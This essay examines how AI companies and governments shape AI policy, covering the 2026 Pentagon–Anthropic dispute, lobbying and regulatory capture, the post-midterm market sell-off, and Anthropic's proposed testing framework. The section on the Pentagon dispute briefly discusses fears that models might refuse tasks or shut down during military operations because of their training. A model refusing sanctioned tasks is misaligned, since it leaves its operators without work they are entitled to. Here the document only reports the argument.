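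The evidence from oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found large oil fields in 1969. Its government taxes petroleum profits at 78% and saves much of the revenue in a fund for the whole population. Norway's experience suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong when it arrives.

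Norway is an incomplete test because its government still needs nearly everyone. Oil pays for nurses and teachers but can't do their jobs, whereas the argument about AI concerns machines that can. Retired people may be a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they receive generous pensions in many democracies because they vote. Voting gives people leverage without a job as long as officials respect the result. However, retirees live in societies where most other adults work, and no country has tested whether elections would still constrain the government if hardly anyone did. The claim is best treated as a plausible warning about extensive automation, and a reason to settle who owns and controls AI before that automation arrives.

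### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could free a government from relying on people's compliance, were also at the center of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model. The department nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

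In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or, in apparent contradiction, perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security.

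Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do even unrelated business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

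Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under a statute that concerns sabotage by adversaries. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to choose other suppliers.

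The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, three judges declined to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority feared that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, not at contractors who openly enforce their own terms.

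On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the September ruling stands, even though Anthropic won in California under the other statute.

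The government had a reasonable democratic argument that elected leaders, not a company's managers, should decide how the military fights. Amodei said publicly that he agreed. This argument justifies changing suppliers, which the department was free to do, but it doesn't justify banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The fear of a shutdown is also weaker than it sounds, because in California the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model after delivery. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, but the department tests each model before using it. The record is more consistent with the government wanting unrestricted discretion, and wanting other suppliers to take note, than with it fearing sabotage.

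Anthropic's terms were voluntary, so they did not amount to steering. If Congress had written the same two limits into law, Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" would have changed little, because the uses Anthropic prohibited would have been illegal.

### The powerful disagree with each other

The Trump administration was divided over Anthropic. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, the company's newest model, even though Hegseth had called the company a danger to national security. In June, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (PYMNTS, *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was back in favor (Reuters, *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief*, 2026), but a senior Pentagon official promptly reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms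 Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

Seventeen former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations also urged the appeals court to rehear the case, saying its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Four technology trade associations, former heads of the armed services, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity had earlier filed briefs for Anthropic. The docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. Briefs do not measure power, but many of the people behind those supporting Anthropic usually do business with the Pentagon or used to run parts of it.

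The companies were no more united. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Altman told his staff "You don't get to weigh in on that" when discussing military operations, according to a transcript quoted in *anthropic*, a collection of posts by Beadon, Moody and colleagues on the technology blog Techdirt. Masnick writes in *dario amodei*, another Techdirt collection, that Amazon, though a backer of Anthropic, alerted the government to the security flaw behind June's suspension of Anthropic's models.

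## How do powerful actors shape AI policy?

When Amazon alerted the government to a flaw in Anthropic's models, it used what political scientists call instrumental power. This is the influence a company gains through deliberate political activity, such as lobbying, donating or hiring former officials. Structural power comes from governments' dependence on a firm's or sector's investment, jobs, revenue or technology, so a company can have it without contacting anyone. Amazon also has structural power, because a governor who wants some of the $200 billion it planned to invest in 2026 has reason to consider its interests even before it lobbies.

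Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues made an early map of the channels of influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry tries to bend US regulation toward its own interests. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems officials take up |
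| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and arguing for preferred rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or employing the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' admiration for the industry |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized some goals to the detriment of others. The counts measure how many experts raised each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. People who study AI policy also read one another's work, so 15 matching answers are weaker evidence than 15 independent observations.

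### From a lobbyist's fee to a clause in a bill

Companies that pay for lobbyists can do work that legislators' offices lack the staff to do. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing legislators' minds. Suppose a senator dislikes a bill that requires outside tests of AI models but has only one aide for all of technology policy. A company's lobbyist sends the aide a two-page amendment that weakens the bill by letting developers test their own models. The senator proposes it, and the committee accepts it because nobody has offered another text.

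Federal disclosure forms don't show how much companies spend on lobbying about AI, because they give only each client's quarterly total across all subjects. In 2025, the last full year, Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying, which also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. OpenAI had reported only $260,000 in 2023. OpenSecrets, a group that compiles the forms, counted 648 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before, though some of them want stricter rules.

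Federal lobbying forms list the bills a lobbyist worked on and the chamber or agency contacted, but not the official's name or which side the client took. People don't have to register if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive can call a senator without appearing on any form. The federal totals also exclude lobbying of state governments, grants to think tanks, and donations to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

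A company that hires a former official gets an employee who knows which person will write the first draft of a rule and can call that person while the draft is still easy to change. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen estimated the value of such connections in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012). Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise hadn't changed, so their clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

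In November 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. A company that sells to the military needs people who understand military purchasing, so the hire doesn't show that OpenAI received any favor. Some executives advise the government without leaving their companies. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) lists the heads of Nvidia, Meta and the chipmaker AMD among the president's outside science advisers.

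### Who supplies the evidence?

AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does. If a company withholds an inconvenient test result, an agency may base its rule on the tests it knows about. A company can also submit more technical material than anyone else can answer, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. Suppose an agency proposes a rule and gets 3,000 pages of comments from companies and 100 pages from everyone else. The law requires the agency to consider them all, so its staff will spend most of their time on the companies' objections. They may soften the rule wherever an unanswered objection could lose the agency a lawsuit.

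Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of such influence in 13,698 public comments on 40 dockets (files on proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. They removed mass mailings and anything under two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

Businesses do not seem to have been winning through superior evidence, since their comments cited fewer sources than those of every other group except individuals, after accounting for length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many sources, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Businesses also cited mostly websites, whereas universities cited research articles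 about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own work, including many outside industry. Only 10 of the 38 organizations responsible for over half of all self-citations were businesses.

These results weaken the claim that companies dominate the open comment process by supplying more evidence than others. They weaken Wagner's argument less, because it is about volume and the results compare comments at equal length. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Citations are an imperfect measure of information too, since a company describing an internal test that only it could run may have nothing to cite. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

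Dockets don't record private meetings or what a company chose not to submit. Tran and colleagues also could not measure influence on final rules, partly because many of the dockets had not yielded a final rule. In the earlier research they review, the first studies of public comments found little business advantage, but later ones by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, so a company that gets a detailed reply may not have changed the rule.

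### Deciding what the problem is

Companies can influence the evidence years before an agency begins work on a rule. A company gives a university laboratory money or computing time, the laboratory chooses questions it can study with that support, and its researchers become the experts whom officials call. The research can neglect questions the company would rather avoid, even if nobody falsifies a result.

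AI research depends heavily on industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This does not prove bias, because a laboratory can take a grant and still publish findings that its sponsor dislikes. Public funding could reduce the dependence. A bipartisan bill, the Create AI Act, would make permanent a federal program that lends computing power and data to researchers who cannot afford their own, according to Gioino (2026) in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*.

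Companies can also affect how lawmakers understand a problem. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI's past and future supported particular policies and made alternatives seem infeasible or even anti-American.

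The way companies define a problem can affect the law written to address it. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of personal control at more than 15 Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020. A senator who accepts this definition will probably write a law that gives people more choices to click on, which may be much cheaper for companies than a law that limits what they may collect.

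A witness's career is a poor guide to the witness's opinions, however. The last of the six hearings featured critics from inside the industry, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, also proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in September 2023, which was hardly a hands-off approach. (Altman had endorsed licensing at the first hearing, so senators may have taken even this idea partly from the industry.)

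### Choosing the court or the capital

A company with enough lawyers can keep fighting a rule after failing to stop it politically. It can sue and ask the judge to suspend the rule until the case is over. Even if the company loses, it may have delayed the rule by a year or two, and legislators elsewhere may drop similar bills to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged a California law on the design of online services for children. A federal judge suspended the law in September 2023, before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech, so the suit was more than a delaying tactic. Anthropic also sued the Pentagon over what it considered illegal punishment.

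Companies can also try to move the decision to a friendlier level of government. A company that keeps losing in state capitals can ask Congress for preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. If Congress agrees, the company faces one set of rules instead of 50, and the federal rules may be weaker. Opponents of the industry do this too. Those who had little hope of help from the Trump administration could take their case against data centers to local voters. Gioino reports that these voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

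### Power without a threat

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described structural power in *The Market as Prison* (1982). In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. If a new rule would make a planned factory less profitable, the company may cancel the factory without meaning to punish anyone. Voters tend to blame the government for lost jobs, so officials avoid such rules, and many are never proposed. Lindblom called the market a prison because this reaction is automatic and limits what governments will consider.

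The pressure is strongest where investment can easily go elsewhere. Gioino cites Cornell researchers who found that data center operators cover only about 38% of the cost of infrastructure associated with their expansion. Suppose a governor wants to recover more by charging a company $50 million, but building in the next state would cost the company only $30 million extra. The company would leave, and the governor would get neither the money nor the jobs. If both states charged the fee, the company would stay and pay it. The states therefore face their own collective action problem.

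According to Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), American states hesitated to adopt social programs before the 1930s partly because they feared losing business to one another. This threat weakened when the federal government took over more of social policy during the Great Depression. So changing who makes a decision can reduce the structural power of business.

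Officials may avoid proposing a bill because they fear how investors will react, but this influence is hard to observe. A bill that nobody proposes leaves no record, and officials may have held back simply because they thought it was a bad idea. The most useful cases to study are those where investors visibly react to a political change, because researchers can then watch what officials do next.

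### The sell-off after the November 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, may have produced such a case. Democrats flipped seven Senate seats, gained at least 39 in the House and picked up five governorships, according to Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026). *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that three of the new governors had promised to re-examine data center expansion. One of them, Gina Hinojosa of Texas, had pledged to halt new construction.

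The table below gives only the price movements. The first-day figures come from Gioino (2026), *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, and the rest come from Mollman.

| Date | Broad market | Companies tied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, November 4 | S&P 500 up 1.6%, Dow up 3% | Vistra (electricity) down 14%, Vertiv (data center equipment) down 13%, Nvidia down 3% |
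| Thursday, November 5 | S&P 500 down 4.4%, Nasdaq Composite down 5.5% | Nvidia down about 9%, AMD down more than 17% |
| Friday, November 6 | S&P 500 up 0.3%, Nasdaq Composite up 1.1% | Nvidia up about 3%, AMD up about 11% |

The Nasdaq 100, which covers the biggest companies in the Nasdaq Composite, lost $2.5 trillion in value on Thursday alone, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Friday's rise recovered less than a fifth of the Nasdaq Composite's loss.

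Commentators mostly attributed the fall to the election. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist quoted in the same story, said the slowdown in data center construction was the theme that would last. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data center capacity they expected the US to add in 2028. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) also linked the fall to the new political landscape. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, agreed about the cause but told Mollman that investors had overreacted, because the Democrats' win would not end the AI buildout.

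The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Investors already knew the main results on Wednesday, when the Dow had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Thursday's fall also followed or coincided with an overnight drop in Asian markets, a rebound in oil prices, and losses of about 11% each for the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm after weak earnings in the technology sector. Technology shares had already been falling for weeks. By Thursday's close the Nasdaq Composite was nearly 12% below its October 6 record, and about 7 percentage points of that drop came before Thursday. Daily Pioneer's *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion market value wipeout amid AI spending concerns* (2026), published three days before the vote, attributed the earlier decline to doubts about whether AI investments would pay off quickly enough. *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash* (Barrett,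 2026) reports that Friday's recovery followed a strong jobs report.

The order in which shares fell is the best evidence that the sell-off had a political cause. Vistra and Vertiv, which would lose business directly if states stopped approving data centers, fell sharply on Wednesday, while some of the big technology companies that pay for the data centers rose. General doubts about AI's profits would more likely have hurt both groups. The election probably contributed to the sell-off, but nobody can say how much of the 5.5% it explains.

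In Lindblom's account, structural power requires officials to hold back for fear of losing investment, so even a purely political sell-off would not be enough to show it. Officials did not hold back at first. The day after the sell-off, NewsRadio WFLA's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) reported that the governor-elect still planned a pause on new data centers until the legislature met in January. Governors of both parties had already imposed limits before the election. The Democrat Kathy Hochul froze permits for new hyperscale data centers in New York for up to a year, and Hinojosa's Republican opponent, Greg Abbott, halted new grid connections in Texas until an audit was complete. President Trump had warned in August that communities rejecting data centers risked becoming "backwards and poor", but in October he suggested that companies could pay them a "dividend". These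 politicians seem to have worried at least as much about voters as about investors.

There was some pressure of the kind Lindblom described. Trump blamed the election for the fall and told Americans that their retirement savings had shrunk because of it. Two weeks later, Gioino wrote that politicians had to address voters' complaints without choking off a technology that drives growth. But a journalist's description of a dilemma doesn't show that anyone dropped a bill. Better evidence would be records showing that a state's officials weakened its plans in 2027 to keep investment.

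### Does money usually win?

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes across many subjects from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile) and the positions of major interest groups. The government made a change about 45% of the time when about four in five affluent people supported it, and about 18% of the time when only one in five did. After accounting for the affluent and the interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect.

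Critics objected that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. Omar Bashir noted that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Gilens replied that it is democracy by coincidence when average citizens get what they want only because richer people want it too. That is a fair point about who has control, but it means the study cannot show that the public usually loses. Someone at the 90th income percentile, with an income of about $146,000 in 2012, is also a poor stand-in for the owner of an AI company.

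*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The resources on each side only weakly predicted the outcome, partly because rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side and partly because changing any policy is difficult. On about 60% of the issues, nothing had changed after four years. Money still matters in the book's account, because it influences which issues attract lobbyists and because existing policies already reflect earlier victories.

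For AI companies, this suggests that preventing a law is easier than getting one passed. A company that opposes a testing requirement can benefit from how hard it is to pass any law. But when the companies asked for an antitrust exemption, they needed the government to act, and the administration was suspicious of them despite their money.

### What would prove capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out what an investigator must show:

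- a benchmark for what the public interest requires, which others can challenge
- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and toward the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift

Suppose a bill requires independent tests of AI models, and after months of lobbying the final law lets companies test their own. An investigator would first need good reasons to think that independent tests serve the public better, after counting their costs and delays. The change is easy to document, but its cause is harder to establish, because legislators might have made the same change after hearing from their own budget office.

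Investigators can sometimes trace a bill's wording to industry. In 2013 the New York Times reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup were reflected in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on financial derivatives. This is strong evidence that industry influenced the bill, but it doesn't show whether the bill was bad for the public.

That question may be hardest to answer for AI, because people disagree about the benchmark. Wei and colleagues' experts feared that capture would leave the United States with too little regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, fears that large technology companies will shape new laws in their own favor, and would rather rely on general rules about fraud and harm. If Congress passed no AI law, many of those experts might conclude that it had been captured, while Dickinson might conclude that it had avoided capture.

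Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Repealing the rules would help the public under strong capture but harm it further under weak capture.

Purely structural power does not meet their third condition. If Hinojosa abandoned the pause because she feared investors would leave, and no company had lobbied or threatened her, the companies would benefit without having captured anyone. Stricter lobbying rules would not have prevented her decision, but an agreement among states to impose the same limits might have.

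## Could regulation entrench the powerful?

Some companies ask for regulation, and critics of the largest AI firms suspect that these firms want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. If the critics are right, a law intended to limit concentrated power could increase it.

### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler developed this suspicion into a theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which governments design and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. Consumers who lose from the rules rarely organize against them, for the reasons Olson gave.

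Stigler listed four things an industry can get from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes for its product, and help in fixing prices. For example, the board that regulated US airlines had not let a single new major carrier start since its creation in 1938. But an industry can lose regulation that benefits it, as happened when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most of the large ones.

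In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulation, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to cooperate. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while pleasing both groups.

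Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI, arguing that people seeking favorable conditions for themselves had co-opted sincere calls for regulation. But a bootlegger's support for a ban doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. An AI executive can also sincerely believe in a rule and profit from it, so the text of a proposed rule is better evidence of whether it would entrench the powerful than its supporters' motives are.

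### What Amodei proposed

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing modeled on the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

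Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents within 15 days. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review.

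A government agency could fine a developer, prohibit further releases until it fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic left open how much freedom the agency should have. Under one option, it could act only by going to court. Under another, it would need a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the evaluator or the developer, and could not rely on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials. But if a qualified evaluator wrongly cleared a model and the paperwork was complete, the agency could do nothing, so a company would have a strong reason to influence its evaluator.

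David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). His prediction about queues fits the comparison with aviation better than the framework itself. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but the framework doesn't require every model to wait for a certificate.

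Other critics think the proposal is too weak. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke".

### Startups, open models and a possible cartel

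Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz invest in startups through their venture capital firm. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of President Biden's order on AI, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". In *Ben Horowitz*, a July 2026 podcast, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed what would happen if a handful of laboratories dominated AI. Horowitz considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition.

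A Wall Street Journal op-ed that the firm republished makes the most specific version of the charge. It argues that large companies can praise open models and benefit from them because they know regulation will apply once an open model becomes good enough to compete. In Stigler's terms, the rules would limit a substitute for the large companies' products. Regulation could also hurt startups that never train a frontier model. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) notes that open tools are cheap and easy to modify, which makes them a natural foundation for startups and researchers. If regulation kept the best open models off the market, exempting startups from the rules would not help them.

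These critics have interests of their own. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, a large company. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for Joe Lonsdale's criticism. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly, which would presumably benefit his own stake.

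In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) attacks calls to slow or ban superintelligence, not the testing proposal. He fears that such limits could help AI companies form a cartel. He argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that each company must keep paying for new models just to keep the customers it has. The companies could escape this by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids that, and customers could still turn to Chinese open models. A government that accepted warnings about superintelligence might remove both obstacles by approving the agreement and banning the Chinese models.

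Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument. If customers switch easily, a firm loses almost as much from a rival's progress as it gains from its own. In the earlier example, if β rose from 0.10 to 0.25, both firms would prefer a joint slowdown once the yearly hazard reached 0.025, rather than 0.10. Their support for a slowdown would then be weaker evidence that the danger was great. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) similarly argues that the leading laboratories could be sincere about pacing and still gain from the extra time. But the government has not acted as Doctorow feared, since the administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging".

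Critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, worry that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power while others are trying to catch up. They would be right if the limit slowed everyone equally. In an August post on X, Amodei said that Anthropic would prefer to slow only the best models and leave challengers free to catch up. The leaders would lose some of their advantage under such a limit, but it would also stop challengers from overtaking them and spare them the expense of their next model.

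### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

If complying with a testing law cost each developer $10 million a year, a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue. A firm with $50 million would pay 20%, which could easily exceed its profit. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August according to Kahn, would pay about 0.015%.

The table compares three ways of paying for the tests. In the last column, the four firms would each pay the same share of revenue, about 0.36%, to cover the $40 million total cost.

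| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million | Shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | Nothing | $0.2 million |
| $400 million | $10 million (2.5%) | Nothing | $1.4 million |
| $600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $10 million (1.7%) | $2.2 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (0.1%) | $36 million |

The exemption removes most of the disadvantage for small firms. A firm that grows past $500 million suddenly owes 2% of its revenue, which is a nuisance but probably not enough to stop a serious challenger. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold. The magazine disagreed, because competing at the frontier takes billions of dollars and a handful of startups might well qualify. But a company that can raise billions can afford $10 million. It may worry more about delay, because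 a month's wait could cost far more than the test.

Kahn compares AI with restaurants, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite the many safety rules they face. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist. The example is less reassuring about frontier AI, where the price of chips limits the number of competitors even without regulation.

An exemption also leaves some risk uncovered. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A small company could train a model above the framework's computing threshold and remain exempt because its revenue and spending are low. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper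 within a year. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years.

Ball also warns of the opposite problem, that a law relying on a fixed computing threshold alone would gradually cover more small firms that might be unable to comply. Requiring a cheap screening test for every model above the threshold, and full testing only for those that showed dangerous abilities, would reduce both problems. If screening cost $100,000, the firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it.

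Size thresholds don't answer the defenders of open models, because the developers of those models can be large. The framework judges a model together with its safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw access, but the developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. So the same standard could block an open model while allowing an equally capable closed one. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi replied to critics of a federal bill that no law can both avoid hard restrictions on open models and prevent a disaster caused by one. That seems right, so if such a disaster is likely enough, some loss of competition may be worth accepting.

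### Do the companies act as Stigler predicted?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. Amodei recalls that in early 2026 most of the industry still wanted Congress to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal rules to replace it. This opposition counts against the simple theory that any regulation helps incumbents, since the largest companies should then have lobbied for safety rules. But companies may still want particular rules.

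The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework, published eight days before Anthropic's, specified preemption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on. If Congress enacted preemption first, companies would be free of state rules before anyone could enforce the federal ones.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state measures that succeeded resemble what the industry already does, while stronger ones failed. Complying with such laws costs the leading companies little and could cost a newcomer more. But legislators may have copied existing practice because they knew it was feasible.

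Ball observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition. Doctorow's examples are mostly compatible with this, because the companies restricted competition through private deals that did not require a law, such as Google's payments of more than $20 billion a year to Apple and secret agreements between companies not to recruit one another's engineers. The AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption is closer to what Stigler described.

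### Would private certifiers be harder to capture?

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and sees political risks in creating one. He proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and which body to use. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing their models. The government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke their licenses.

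Competition among certifiers could lower costs, and no single official would control every release. Developers would leave a certifier that demanded pointless paperwork, but they might also leave one that asked difficult questions. If a certifier's only clients were four frontier developers paying equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a quarter. Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency, but they depend on a government willing to close a lenient certifier, and the developers that certifier had approved would lobby against closing it.

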